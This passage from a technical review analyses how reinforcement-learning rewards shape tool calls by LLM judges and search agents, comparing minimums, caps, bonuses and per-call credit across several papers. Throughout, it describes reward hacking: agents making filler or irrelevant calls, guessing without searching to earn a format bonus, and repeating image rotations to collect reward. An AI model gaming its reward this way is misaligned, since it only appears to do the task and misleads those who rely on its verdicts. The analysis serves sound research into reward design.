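| 7 or 8 | 0.075 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| 9 or 10 | 0.0375 | 1.0875 | 0.0875 |

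The row for four calls has no right verdict because a correct rollout with four calls would have made m equal to four.

As the last column shows, wrong rollouts can earn the bonus, because the formula only requires at least one rollout in the group to be correct. A model that fails to work out a claim in one rollout can therefore still gain 0.15 by making four calls instead of three, as long as another rollout on the same claim succeeds.

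The minimum also rewards unnecessary searches. If the first two searches settle a claim, stopping there earns 1.05, while two more searches can raise this to 1.20. If training keeps groups where every verdict is right, GRPO magnifies this difference within them, as it does a small penalty. Wang, Qiu and colleagues reduce the problem by removing claims that the model got right in all three attempts before reinforcement learning. The 7,483 training examples that remain are harder, so fewer of them need only two searches.

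### How OpenFC's bonus changed the calls

The minimum affected OpenFC before reinforcement learning began. The model imitated 4,361 examples of fact checking, which Wang, Qiu and colleagues had filtered to keep only correct ones with more than three tool calls. This filter is nearly the opposite of TIR-Judge's. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.28 calls per claim before imitation and 9.92 after it.

They then compared several versions of the reinforcement learning. "Reweighting" means larger updates on claims whose correct label is "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". The first four columns of figures show accuracy in percent, and the last two show calls per claim:

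| Training | AVeriTeC | SciFact | QuanTemp++ | ClaimPlus | Searches | Page visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.2 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 7.20 | 2.72 |
| GRPO | 71.6 | 81.4 | 73.6 | 52.5 | 5.99 | 2.02 |
| GRPO with reweighting | 74.0 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 58.8 | 4.33 | 2.11 |
| GRPO with the bonus | 70.6 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 60.0 | 7.61 | 0.59 |
| GRPO with both | 75.4 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 65.6 | 6.72 | 2.35 |

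Adding the bonus to plain GRPO barely changed the total number of calls, which rose from 8.02 to 8.20, but page visits fell by 71% and searches rose by 27%. This may be because OpenFC counts a search as one call even if it contains up to three queries, each returning several snippets, whereas a visit opens a single page. When the reward depends on the number of calls, searching yields more material per call, even if a snippet is weaker evidence than the page it comes from.

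Accuracy rose on three of the four sets despite the loss of page visits, so the shift was not generally harmful. Accuracy fell by one point on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims. The shift disappeared when the model trained with both the bonus and reweighting, but the experiment does not show why.

With reweighting already in place, adding the efficiency bonus increased calls from 6.43 to 9.07 per claim. A reward that is zero for three calls or fewer can easily have this effect, because adding calls to a short rollout can raise its reward. The extra calls may have been useful. Accuracy on ClaimPlus, whose claims were not in the training data, rose by 6.9 points, or 11 claims out of 160. On the other three sets it rose by 1.4 points or less. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

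On QuanTemp++, a set of numerical claims, the share of queries or page visits that were exact repeats fell from 8.27% after imitation to 0.19% after the full training. Near-repeats fell from 11.24% to 3.33%. This is some evidence against repetition, the crudest kind of filler. However, a new query can still be irrelevant, and detecting that requires a closer look at the rollouts.

OpenFC is also more lenient than TIR-Judge about failed calls. If a search service times out or a page is unavailable, training leaves that call's tokens out of the loss. Training therefore doesn't discourage sensible calls that fail for outside reasons, but it still penalizes badly formed ones.

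### A target that depends on the answer

A reward can also set a target number of calls, which works as a soft minimum and a soft cap at once. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DR-MMSearchAgent*, did this for an agent that answers questions about images. Correctness has a weight of 0.7 and format a weight of 0.2. The remaining term is

0.1 × exp(−(n − μ)² / (2σ²))

Here n is the number of calls, μ is the target number, and σ is how far n can be from μ before the agent loses most of this reward term. After a wrong answer, μ is higher and σ is smaller, on the theory that the agent failed because it had too little evidence.

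Suppose μ is 4 and σ is 1.2 after a wrong answer. Four calls then earn the full 0.1, one call earns 0.004 and no calls earn almost nothing. In a group where every answer is wrong, GRPO magnifies these differences and pushes the agent toward four calls, whether or not they find anything. This may help an agent that gives up too early, but it also encourages useless searches on questions the agent cannot answer with any number of calls. A fixed penalty on calls would instead push the agent toward fewer calls in such groups.

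On FVQA-test, adding this term raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.5 points, depending on the rest of the training method. Wang, Yan and colleagues also compared two targets. Raising the target from 3 to 4 increased accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8% and the average number of turns from seven to nine. The agent's training data already encouraged wide searching, because it included 3,602 questions designed to need at least three steps. A judge with the same target would see many prompts that need no tool call.

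### Minimums and filler calls

The clearest minimum is in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which gives a search agent at Amazon a positive reward only if at least two of its tool calls succeed. An earlier version gave a bonus for putting an answer in the required format, and the agent learned to get it by guessing without searching. Chang and colleagues removed that bonus, and the two-call minimum now blocks rewards for guesses made without tools.

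The minimum suits Chang and colleagues' training questions. They removed every question that the agent answered correctly without tools in at least one of eight attempts, about a quarter of the total, so the rest mostly need research. But they acknowledge that the minimum checks only that calls ran, not whether the answer depends on them. An agent can recall an answer from memory, run two irrelevant searches and receive the full reward. The researchers look for this by reading rollouts and do not try to prevent it through the reward.

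For a judge, such a minimum would encourage filler calls on every prompt that needs fewer than two. In the chat case, a verdict without calls would earn nothing, while two useless calls would raise the average reward to 0.75. In the word-count case, one program is enough, so the second would be filler. Because only successful calls count, the safest filler is a program too simple to fail. Adding TIR-Judge's error rule would strengthen this incentive, since a crash in a more complex check would cut the judge's reward by 90%.

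Rufus-Air has a milder penalty for errors. Its reward falls in proportion to the share of badly formed calls, by at most half. If TIR-Judge's reward halved after an error instead of falling to a tenth, skipping the word count would raise the average reward only when more than 75% of attempts failed.

### Caps and hard cases

A cap does the most harm when one call can check only a small part of a response. Three programs are often enough for a judge that runs code, because a single program can count words, look for capitals and test for a keyword. Searches are harder to combine. Suppose a response makes eight factual claims, one of them false, and each search checks one claim. A judge limited to three searches would find the false claim 37.5% of the time if it chose claims at random. It could do better by checking the most doubtful claims first, but five claims would still go unchecked.

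A cap on tool calls can cut off more successful rollouts as training goes on. The Rufus-Air agent could make up to 100 calls per question. In the samples that Chang and colleagues examined, the number of rollouts with more than 45 calls rose from 49 in the middle of the run to 133 at the end, and the share of these that succeeded rose from 24% to 43%. A cap of 45 would have cut off about 12 successful rollouts in the earlier sample and about 57 in the later one. A developer who chose the cap by watching the earlier model would have seen little reason to allow long searches.

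Long searches still fail more often than short ones. On BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, the trained agent was right 88% of the time when it finished within 25 rounds of calls, 64% of the time with 25 to 50 rounds, and less than 30% of the time with more than 50. Chang and colleagues treat more than 50 rounds as a sign that the search is stuck. But harder questions take longer, so these figures do not show that stopping earlier would have produced better answers.

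About 10% of the BrowseComp attempts ran out of tokens or context, and almost none of those were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in a similar way as a judge. Rufus-Air's training subtracts 0.1 when the agent exhausts its budget without answering, so even a wrong answer gets a higher reward than no answer. A judge under a cap could have the same incentive to give its best verdict based on what it has checked.

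## Bonuses for calling tools

Caps and no-tool rules restrain a judge that already calls tools. A judge that rarely tries them has the opposite problem, because under an outcome-only reward the push toward calling shrinks with the call rate q. Some developers therefore add a bonus b to the reward of any rollout that contains a call. The push becomes

push = q(1 − q)(p1 − p0 + b)

A bonus can reinforce a tool call only if the judge samples one, but when it does, the bonus raises that rollout's advantage. If all eight verdicts in a group are right and only one rollout made a call, an outcome-only reward gives every rollout an advantage of zero. Adding a bonus of any size gives the rollout with the call an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38.

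A bonus can also keep a judge calling tools while it still uses them badly. The untrained Qwen3-8B judge lost 23 points of accuracy on checkable instructions when it could run code. A bonus of 0.25 would have outweighed that loss, giving training time to improve the judge's calls. But the bonus continues to reward calls after the judge has learned to use the tool, including on prompts where a call adds nothing.

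### A bonus for choosing the right search engine

The judge in *OpenReward* compares two long answers to a question. Before choosing one, it can search Wikipedia, a collection of scientific papers, or PubMed, a database of medical research. Its reward simplifies to

reward = correctness × (1 + 0.5 × T)

T is 1 if the judge chose the right search engine and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict therefore earns 1.5 or 1, and a wrong one earns nothing.

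T measures whether the model chose the right search engine, not whether the search was useful. The training questions come from Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and medical texts, so the right engine is presumably the one that matches the question's source. A vague query to that engine gets the same T score as a query that finds the decisive passage.

In one printed example, the question is how foreign influences shaped Romanian culture. The judge searches Wikipedia and notes that the results, about Slavic influences, fit answer A. It then picks A for being more detailed and specific. The verdict is right, but the judge could have compared the amount of detail without searching. In training, a search like this would earn the full bonus.

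The researchers also trained the judge with three other rewards:

| Reward | What the judge did |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | Avoided searching, wrote shorter responses and became less accurate |
| Correctness × (1 + T) | Judged about as accurately as with the standard reward |
| Correctness + 0.5 × T | Searched too much, in training and in tests |

The first result is surprising because the judge's instructions encourage it to search. The training data may partly explain it. In each pair, the same language model wrote the better answer with access to a source document and the worse answer without one. One printed example of a worse answer begins with a statement that the information provided does not cover the topic. A judge could learn to reject such answers without searching, which would raise p0.

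Such clues are of limited use, however. RM-R1, a judge with the same base model but no tools, reached only 68.0% accuracy after further training on the same pairs, while the judge with search reached 91.3%. Searching could improve accuracy a lot, and the outcome-only judge probably stopped searching before it learned to do it well.

The accuracy figures in the ablation of the larger bonus do not match the main results. In the main table, the standard judge scores 93%, 90% and 91% on the three test sets, an average of 91.33%. The ablation compares the larger bonus with the standard one as 89.60 against 86.90. If the scores are in that order, the standard judge's 86.90 is 4.4 points below its average in the main table. If they are reversed, its score is 89.60, which is still 1.7 points below. The ablation may have used a separate or shorter training run.

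*OpenReward* reports that a t-test found no significant difference between the two bonuses. On 2,000 test pairs, the 2.7-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which would usually be significant, so the test may have compared the three averages rather than individual verdicts. Either way, the gap is weak evidence that one bonus is better if the standard judge's own score can move by 1.7 points or more.

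For the other two rewards, the evidence is training curves and descriptions of behavior, without call rates. The definition of T is also uncertain. *OpenReward* gives the range of the last reward in the table as −0.5 to 1.5, which is possible only if choosing the wrong engine lowers the reward by 0.5 instead of leaving it unchanged. In that case, the judge searched too much even though some searches lowered its reward.

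### What the correctness condition changes

The standard reward pays the bonus only when the verdict is right. This correctness condition sounds like protection against needless calls, but it provides little. For the three invented cases and a bonus of 0.5, the table shows the average reward with one call minus the average reward without it:

| Illustrative case | No bonus | Bonus with the condition | Bonus without the condition |
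|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count constraint | +0.36 | +0.84 | +0.86 |
| Obscure factual claim | +0.06 | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Chat reply | 0.00 | +0.375 | +0.50 |

On the chat reply, the judge is right 75% of the time with or without a tool call. With the condition, its average reward is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 if it calls a tool and 0.75 if it does not. The condition removes only the bonuses for wrong verdicts, which would add an average of 0.125 here.

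A tool call can raise the average reward even when it makes the judge less accurate. With the condition, this happens whenever p1 × 1.5 exceeds p0, so a judge that is right 75% of the time without a call gets a higher average reward by calling as long as it is still right more than 50% of the time. Without the condition, the threshold is 25%. This may also explain why doubling the bonus changed so little in *OpenReward*. With a bonus of 0.5, calling already raises the average reward in all three cases, so a bonus of 1 favors the same behavior.

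The condition matters most in groups where every verdict is wrong. The next table compares two groups of eight rollouts, in which four rollouts make a call and four do not. In the mixed group, three of each four reach the right verdict, as in the chat case. The figures are advantages:

| Rollout | Mixed group, with condition | Mixed group, without | All wrong, with condition | All wrong, without |
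|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a call | +0.96 | +1.00 | – | – |
| Right, no call | +0.11 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Wrong, with a call | −1.61 | −1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Wrong, no call | −1.61 | −2.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

The condition keeps groups with no right verdict from affecting training. Without it, training pushes the judge to call tools on prompts it cannot judge, even though none of the calls led to a right verdict. This fits the excessive searching in *OpenReward*.

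When every verdict is right, the condition makes no difference. Under both rewards, rollouts with a call get +1 and the others get −1, even if the bonus is small, because GRPO rescales the rewards. These are often the easiest prompts, where a call is most likely to be needless. Discarding groups with unanimous verdicts would remove this pressure to call tools, but the mixed group would still favor calls because a right verdict without a call gets almost no reinforcement there.

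### A judge trained to call tools first

If a bonus is most useful early in training, a developer could give it at the start and reward accuracy later. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) did this in *ARM-Thinker* for a judge of answers about images and documents. The judge can enlarge part of an image, retrieve pages from a long document, or run one of 19 text checks, such as a word count. They first trained the judge, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to imitate examples of judging, some with tool calls, and then trained it with two stages of GRPO.

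In the first stage, the reward ignores the verdict. The judge earns a format reward, plus an attempt bonus if it makes any call. The second stage uses these rewards:

| Verdict | Calls | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | At least one | Format + attempt bonus |
| Right | None that succeeded | Format + accuracy |
| Right | At least one that succeeded | Format + accuracy + success bonus |

The second stage therefore still rewards calls, even when the verdict is wrong. Ding and colleagues describe the success bonus as credit for calls that contribute directly to a right verdict, but the formula requires only a successful call and a right verdict, so a pointless crop of the image can earn the bonus.

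Let s be the success bonus and t the attempt bonus, and count a right verdict as 1. If the call succeeds, making it changes the average reward by

p1 − p0 + s·p1 + t(1 − p1)

On the chat reply this is positive for any bonuses above zero. If s and t are equal, the formula reduces to a flat bonus without a correctness condition. This makes the ablation hard to interpret, because one of the alternatives was exactly such a bonus:

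| Reward | Calls per judgment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format only | About 0.7 | 77.5% |
| With a fixed bonus for calling a tool | About 1.15 | 78.5% |
| ARM-Thinker's reward | About 1.12 | Highest of the three |

Ding and colleagues conclude that the fixed bonus causes overuse, while their own reward teaches the judge to call tools when the context warrants it. They note that the call rate under their reward leveled off and fell slightly after step 54. But the two rates differ by only three calls per 100 judgments, and an average rate does not show whether the judge called tools on the right prompts. The comparison supports only the narrower finding that both bonuses increased calls and that accuracy rose with them.

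Unlike the one in *OpenReward*, the accuracy-only judge kept calling tools. Its training data may explain the difference. Ding and colleagues took the reinforcement learning prompts from two datasets chosen for tasks that need cropping or page retrieval, then removed prompts that the base model got right in all five attempts. This selection would also hide much of the harm a bonus can do, since few of the remaining prompts resemble the chat case.

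To measure what the tools contributed, they tested the base model and the trained judge with and without them. ARMBench-VL is their own benchmark for judges. On the other three, the model answers questions about images instead of judging responses. The figures are accuracy in percent:

| Benchmark | Base, no tools | Base, with tools | Trained, no tools | Trained, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
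| ARMBench-VL | 46.1 | 44.3 | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| V* Bench | 75.4 | 50.3 | 82.2 | 86.4 |
| HRBench-4K | 69.1 | 60.1 | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| HRBench-8K | 64.6 | 51.8 | 70.5 | 73.7 |

Tools hurt the judge's performance before training and helped it afterward. Training raised the judge's score on ARMBench-VL by 18.5 points, but 13.1 of those points remained when it had no tools. The other 5.4 points are the average benefit of having tools, on a benchmark designed to require them. Ding and colleagues reported at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, that average accuracy across three benchmarks for judges rose 16.2 points, from 47.8% to 64.0%. That gain also combines better judging with better use of tools.

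*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* trains an agent to answer questions about images in a similar two-stage program, but its first stage rewards correct tool use. For a crop, the reward depends on how well the crop covers the relevant region of the image, and missing part of that region counts ten times as heavily as including extra background. Half the reward depends on the best tool use in the rollout and half on the one the agent cites in its answer. The second stage rewards only accuracy and format, so a needless call no longer earns anything extra. When the researchers combined tool and accuracy rewards in a single stage, their models often fell back on reasoning in text alone.

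### Bonuses that level off or shrink

A bonus can also depend on the number of calls. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, trained a research agent to work with search engines that may miss a page if the query uses the wrong name or keyword. They wanted the agent to keep rewording its queries. If y is a grade for the answer, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and n is the number of calls, the reward before penalties is

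0.9y × (1 + min(0.005n, 0.15))

Each of the first 30 calls adds 0.0045 to the reward for a fully right answer, up to a total of 0.135. A partly right answer gets a smaller bonus, and a wrong one gets none. Each repeated piece of content incurs a separate penalty of 0.05, which cancels the bonus from about 11 calls and discourages the simplest filler.

In tests, the agent averaged 54.9 calls per question, well past the point where the bonus stops growing. Another agent trained with the same bonus averaged only 29.5. It kept every tool output in full, which left it less room to continue, while the first agent kept only the five most recent in full. The first agent was also more accurate, scoring 59.8% against 49.6% on XBench, a set of research questions. Nong and colleagues varied how the agent handled its context but not the bonus, so their results do not show how many calls the bonus caused.

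For a judge, 30 rewarded tool calls would be far too many on most prompts. In the word-count case, running one program is enough to check the count, but the reward would favor 29 more calls.

*S1-VL* (2026), from the developer ScienceOne AI, combines a bonus for using a tool with a term that favors few calls. The model answers scientific questions about images and can write Python code to crop or enlarge them. Its original reward had no bonus:

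0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × efficiency

The efficiency score was 1 for zero or one tool call and fell with each further call. The model learned never to use a tool. Skipping the tool kept the full efficiency score and made a high consistency score easier to get, because the model only had to give an answer that followed from its reasoning. If it cropped the image, the crop also had to contain enough information to answer the question.

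The developers then changed the efficiency score for no calls from 1 to 0 and moved half of that score's weight to a bonus for making at least one call. Together, the two terms add 0.20 to the reward for one call, 0.16 for four calls, 0.10 for eight and nothing for no calls.

The new reward encourages tool calls even when they don't improve reasoning or accuracy, although *S1-VL* describes it as encouraging them only when they do. A right answer with a perfect consistency score earns 0.8 without a call and can earn 1.0 with one, even if the crop did not help. The revision stopped the model from abandoning tools, but it made answering without a call the worst option on every question, including those that need no tool.

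The examples the model imitated before reinforcement learning helped limit needless tool calls. When an image operation contributed little to an answer, the developers removed it and kept the example as text-only reasoning. Without this step, the model called tools more often when it didn't need them, and its accuracy on a set of medical images fell from 58.4% to 51.4%.

### Paying for tools that the task needs

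Another way to limit needless calls is to reward only particular tools on particular tasks. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, did this for CodeVision, an agent that answers questions about images and writes code to edit them. For many training questions, they knew which tools the agent needed because they had rotated or flipped the image, or had chosen text too small to read without enlarging it. If a question needs N tools, the agent earns a reward of 1/N the first time it uses each one correctly. For a crop, the reward depends on how closely the chosen area matches the right one, and later crops earn reward only for improving that match.

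Other tools, such as one that raises the contrast of a blurry image, may help without being required. To find them, the method divides the eight rollouts for a question into those that used an optional tool and those that did not. It gives a bonus if the rollouts with the tool were right more often and at most one rollout without it was right. The bonus is proportional to the difference in accuracy and goes only to rollouts that used the tool and answered correctly.

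That difference is a rough estimate of p1 − p0, so this bonus comes closer than the others to rewarding useful calls. With four rollouts of each kind, a judge would receive it in about 18% of groups in the word-count case, 8% for the obscure claim and 5% for the chat reply. These rates rank the cases correctly by how useful a check is, but even the most useful check would usually earn no bonus, because four guesses usually include at least two right verdicts. Guo and colleagues also give a separate bonus for any right answer that used an optional tool, which brings back the incentive for needless calls that the comparison was meant to avoid.

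Rewarding agents for calling required tools also led them to make unnecessary calls. An agent trained without penalties correctly rotated an image by 90 degrees, then kept rotating it to seek more reward and got the answer wrong. Others kept adjusting a crop after they had found the answer. The full reward therefore penalizes taking more than one extra turn, answering correctly after a crop that almost entirely missed the relevant region, and rotating or flipping an image that needed no tool. The next table shows accuracy in percent. MVToolBench requires the agent to both correct an image's orientation and enlarge part of it.

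| Training | V* Bench | MVToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 74.6 | 18.1 |
| Full reward | 83.7 | 60.1 |
| Without payments for tools | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| Without penalties | 71.2 | 55.9 |

On V* Bench, the agent trained with bonuses for calling tools but without penalties did worse than both the untrained model and the agent trained without bonuses. On MVToolBench, where every question needs several tools, the bonuses helped even without the penalties.

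Developers can set such bonuses only if they know which tool a task needs. *Synthesize and Reward* gives its agent a bonus for calling the tools named in a reference solution. The researchers added the bonus because their agent learned to write valid calls well before it learned to choose the right tools. *ARCHER* (2026), which studies small models that solve problems with a calculator, also uses reference solutions to reward models for avoiding unnecessary calls. If the solution needs no calculation, the model gets a full tool score of 1 for making no call and 0.8 for making any. If it does need calculation, simply using the calculator earns only 0.2, and most of the score depends on whether the model's work agrees with the calculator's results.

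Yang and colleagues penalize unnecessary calls but chose not to reward necessary ones, because they did not want to encourage gratuitous use. For a judge, bonuses may be practical on some prompts. If a prompt sets a word limit, a developer can tell that code will help and reward the judge for running it, but no such rule identifies which factual claims are worth a search.

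## Crediting each call for what it changed

A bonus for calling a tool rewards the call whether or not its output affected the verdict. An outcome-only reward gives every token of a judgment the same credit, as *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. Another approach is to ask the judge for its verdict just before a call and again after it, then credit the call for any improvement.

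Suppose a judge must choose between two responses, one of which breaks a word limit. It runs three programs. The first only prints the word "checked", the second counts the words, and the third repeats the count. The table shows the judge's chance of giving the right verdict if it stopped at each point:

| Point in the rollout | Chance of a right verdict | Credit for the call |
|---|---|---|
| Before any call | 0.55 | – |
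| After the empty print | 0.55 | 0 |
| After the word count | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| After the repeated count | 0.93 | 0 |

Only the word count earns anything.

### Why splitting or repeating calls earns nothing

The credits add up to 0.38, which is the last chance minus the first, because everything in between cancels:

(0.55 − 0.55) + (0.93 − 0.55) + (0.93 − 0.93) = 0.93 − 0.55

Any other series of calls that raises the judge's chance of being right from 0.55 to 0.93 earns the same total, 0.38. Splitting the count into two programs might earn 0.15 and 0.23. A program that misled the judge and lowered its chance to 0.30 would earn −0.25, and the count that corrected the error would earn +0.63. But if training replaced negative credits with zero, these two calls would earn 0.63 in total, so the judge could earn more by running a misleading program first.

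The same cancellation underlies potential-based reward shaping, a method of giving a learner feedback before a task ends. The potential measures how promising the current position is, and the feedback for each step is the change in potential. Here the potential is the chance of a right verdict. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this feedback leaves the best strategy unchanged if the potential is zero once the task is over. In the example, the feedback would then be −0.93 for giving the verdict and −0.55 for the whole rollout. Every rollout that starts at 0.55 gets that total, so the feedback cannot give one of them an advantage over another.

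Credit for calls usually leaves out the final −0.93. *Tev* (2026), on agents that carry out long tasks in a computer workspace, also keeps the final potential and explains that this deliberately changes the objective. For a judge, the change is small. If the credit has weight w and each call has a penalty c, a call raises the expected reward when (1 + w)(p1 − p0) > c. With *Tev*'s weight of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.05, p1 − p0 only has to exceed 0.04, so training would favor some calls that gain slightly less than their penalty.

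The proof also assumes that the learner cannot change the potential function, but a judge can, because the potential comes from its own opinion. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) raises this objection for agents that earn rewards by predicting what they will observe next. It adds that under GRPO, step rewards that cancel in the sum can still dominate the update if training divides by the spread of the individual step rewards instead of the spread of the totals.

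### How TACO credits a call

Estimating a chance such as 0.55 to within 10 points takes about 100 sampled verdicts. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, use one answer before the call and one after it. They trained agents that answer questions about images and can write Python to crop, enlarge or rotate an image, or to calculate. For each rollout with a call, training goes through these steps:

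1. After the agent's first stretch of reasoning, and before its code runs, insert the marker that opens an answer. The model then writes the answer it would give at that point.
2. Run the code, let the agent reason about the output, and collect a second answer in the same way.
3. Score each answer +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is unreadable.
4. Subtract the first score from the second.

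A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one gets +2, the reverse gets −2, and a call that changes nothing gets 0. GRPO computes one advantage from these scores and another from the final answers. Training adds the two resulting losses, with a weight of 0.15 on the loss from the call scores and 1 on the loss from the final answers.

TACO also limits which tokens receive the advantage from the final answer:

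| Answer before and after the call | Difference | Reasoning before the call | Code and later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | +2 | Credit | Credit |
| Right both times | 0 | Credit | Nothing |
| Wrong both times | 0 | Blame | Nothing |
| Right, then wrong | −2 | Nothing | Blame |

The third row avoids discouraging attempts on hard questions, and the last keeps sound reasoning from being blamed for a bad call. The table follows the equation in the main text, but the pseudocode in the appendix gives the later reasoning credit or blame in every case, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

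TACO does not penalize tool calls. When the model answers correctly but did not need its call, training reinforces the reasoning before the call but not the code. When the model answers correctly without a call, training reinforces all the tokens, so it favors skipping the call unless every answer in the group is right.

Under the third row, training can also discourage an empty call less than a guess made without a call. Suppose four of eight rollouts count words with code and reach the right verdict, and two of those counts corrected a wrong opinion. Two more rollouts guess without a call, and two run an empty print and then guess, with one right guess in each pair. Right verdicts get an advantage of +0.58 and wrong ones −1.73, so guessing without a call averages −0.58. The code in the empty prints gets nothing from the final verdicts and only about −0.1 from the weighted differences.

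If a rollout contains several calls, TACO collects the second answer only after the last call. The three programs in the first example would all be credited with the same difference, so the empty print would get credit for the word count. Feng and colleagues leave credit for individual calls to future work, since their agents almost always made only one. Asking for an answer after every call would give each program its own difference, but would add a few short answers to each rollout.

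### What TACO's results show

Built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the agent averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for PyVision-RL, the best of the similar agents in the comparison. Feng and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time. Accuracy in percent was:

| Training | V* Bench | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | MathVision | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 76.4 | 68.8 | 65.3 | 27.0 | 64.7 | 60.4 |
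| Full TACO | 89.6 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 35.8 | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| Sum of the two scores, not the difference | 85.1 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 31.1 | 65.9 | 67.5 |
| Final-answer advantage on every token | 87.4 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 70.0 |

An agent can raise the sum by settling on an answer early in its reasoning, because both probes then copy that answer. The agent trained on the sum gained accuracy reward fastest at first but ended below the one trained with standard GRPO. Taking the difference instead cancels the effect of an answer that appears in both probes.

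The ablation shows that the sum is a bad reward, but it doesn't show how much rewarding the difference helps, because the table has no version without process credit. The effect may be modest, since lowering the weight on the differences from 0.15 to 0.05 reduced the twelve-benchmark average only from 68.1% to 67.8%.

The agent was also faster than its rivals, taking 2.3 seconds per question on V* Bench, compared with 3.6 for PyVision-RL. Its responses shortened from about 720 tokens to 640 during training. Feng and colleagues infer that it learned to crop only when cropping helps, although shorter reasoning could produce some of the same savings.

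### Paying for evidence only when search was needed

TACO has the model answer before it receives the evidence, while *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes the evidence afterward. Its agents answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. After an agent answers, the researchers return to the point just before its final answer, delete the retrieved passages but keep its queries and reasoning, and have the model answer again. If the answer changes, the original relied on the passages. But an agent can rely on a passage for a fact it already knew, so the researchers also test whether the model can answer with search disabled.

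Running both tests on every rollout would be slow. Cheng and colleagues run them on 300 separate questions and train two small classifiers to predict the results from the model's activations. One estimates b, the chance that the model can answer without searching. The other estimates d, the chance that deleting the passages would change the answer. A right answer then earns:

- 1 + λ·d·(1 − b) after one search
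- 1 + λ·d·(1 − b) − η after two or more searches
- 1 + α·b without a search

The weights λ, η and α are fixed, and a wrong answer always gets a lower reward than a right one. Because the reward multiplies d by 1 − b, relying on evidence adds little to the reward when the model could have answered without it.

The researchers retrain the classifiers every 25 updates, which makes them much more accurate. At checkpoint 150 of the 7-billion-parameter agent, a classifier that had not been retrained could tell an answer that relied on the passages from one that did not 61% of the time, compared with 89% for a retrained classifier. For judging the need to search, accuracy was 50% without retraining, no better than chance, and 80% with it.

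The next table compares agents of that size on NQ. The third column shows how often an agent kept its original answer after the researchers replaced the fact that supported it, so lower is better. IGPO, a form of before-and-after credit, rewards each turn for raising the probability of the reference answer. Another baseline uses GPT-5 to score how well the evidence in each rollout supports the answer.

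| Training | Right answers | Answers unchanged by altered evidence | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.7% | 4.6% | 3.09 |
| IGPO | 48.0% | 5.0% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5 as scorer | 47.0% | 3.3% | 2.98 |
| SAAS | 48.6% | 3.8% | 2.05 |
| Search-G1 | 51.2% | 2.8% | 1.86 |

IGPO produced more correct answers than Search-R1, but its answers did not depend more on the evidence. Search-G1 did best in every column, though its accuracy lead over the strongest rivals could be due to chance.

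Ablations on 2WikiMultiHopQA show why the reward needs both d and b. Without the reliance term, the agent made 1.80 searches per question instead of 2.50, and accuracy fell from 47.5% to 46.3%. When the researchers kept that term but dropped the factor 1 − b, searches rose to 2.76 and accuracy fell to 44.4%.

For a judge, lucky guesses would inflate b, to about 0.6 in the word-count case. If λ and α were both 0.5, a right verdict based on a count would earn at most 1.2, and a lucky guess would earn 1.3. Counting would still earn more on average, because it leads to the right verdict more often, but the judge would learn to guess from groups in which every verdict is right.

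### A separate model that scores calls

*Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) trains a second model to score each call. DeepSeek-R1 first reads complete rollouts and labels whether each call was necessary for progress and whether its query or code was good. A call scores 1 only if it passes on both. A 3-billion-parameter model then learns from 10,000 labeled rollouts to predict these scores.

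The instructions for labeling code accept a program that checks a result the agent worked out by hand, whereas *Spurious Tool Use* labels double-checking as unnecessary. They still reject a second program that repeats the same calculation. This distinction would suit a judge, whose useful calls often verify a conclusion it has already reached.

During reinforcement learning, each call's score, times a small weight, becomes a reward at the end of that call. These scores are not differences, so they do not cancel. Two good searches earn twice as much as one. The effect was clearest when Ma and colleagues rewarded only the quality of the query. The figures are averages over seven sets of questions, for a 3-billion-parameter search agent trained with PPO:

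| Labels used for the call reward | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome-only) | 32.8% | – |
| Quality only | 31.1% | 3.96 |
| Necessity only | 32.3% | 2.82 |
| Both | 34.9% | 2.75 |

Using either label alone worked slightly worse than using no call reward. With both labels, raising the call reward's weight from 0.05 to 0.30 lowered accuracy from 34.9% to 30.6%.

GRPO introduced the opposite problem. When Ma and colleagues normalized all the call scores in a group together, the agent learned to make fewer calls. Later calls tend to score lower because they build on earlier mistakes, so long rollouts looked bad. Comparing each call only with others at the same position in their rollouts raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5% and the average number of calls per question from 2.36 to 2.72.

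With that correction, the call reward improved GRPO's accuracy from 46.9% to 48.6% for a 7-billion-parameter search agent and from 52.2% to 53.7% for a math agent of the same size.

### What earns credit, and which tokens receive it

The three methods differ in what they reward and where they apply the reward. TACO assigns much of its credit to particular stretches of text, Search-G1 changes the reward for the whole rollout, and Ma and colleagues attach a score to each call. Comparing their results cannot show which choice matters more. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) varied the two choices separately, using the same model and the same 14,000 training questions.

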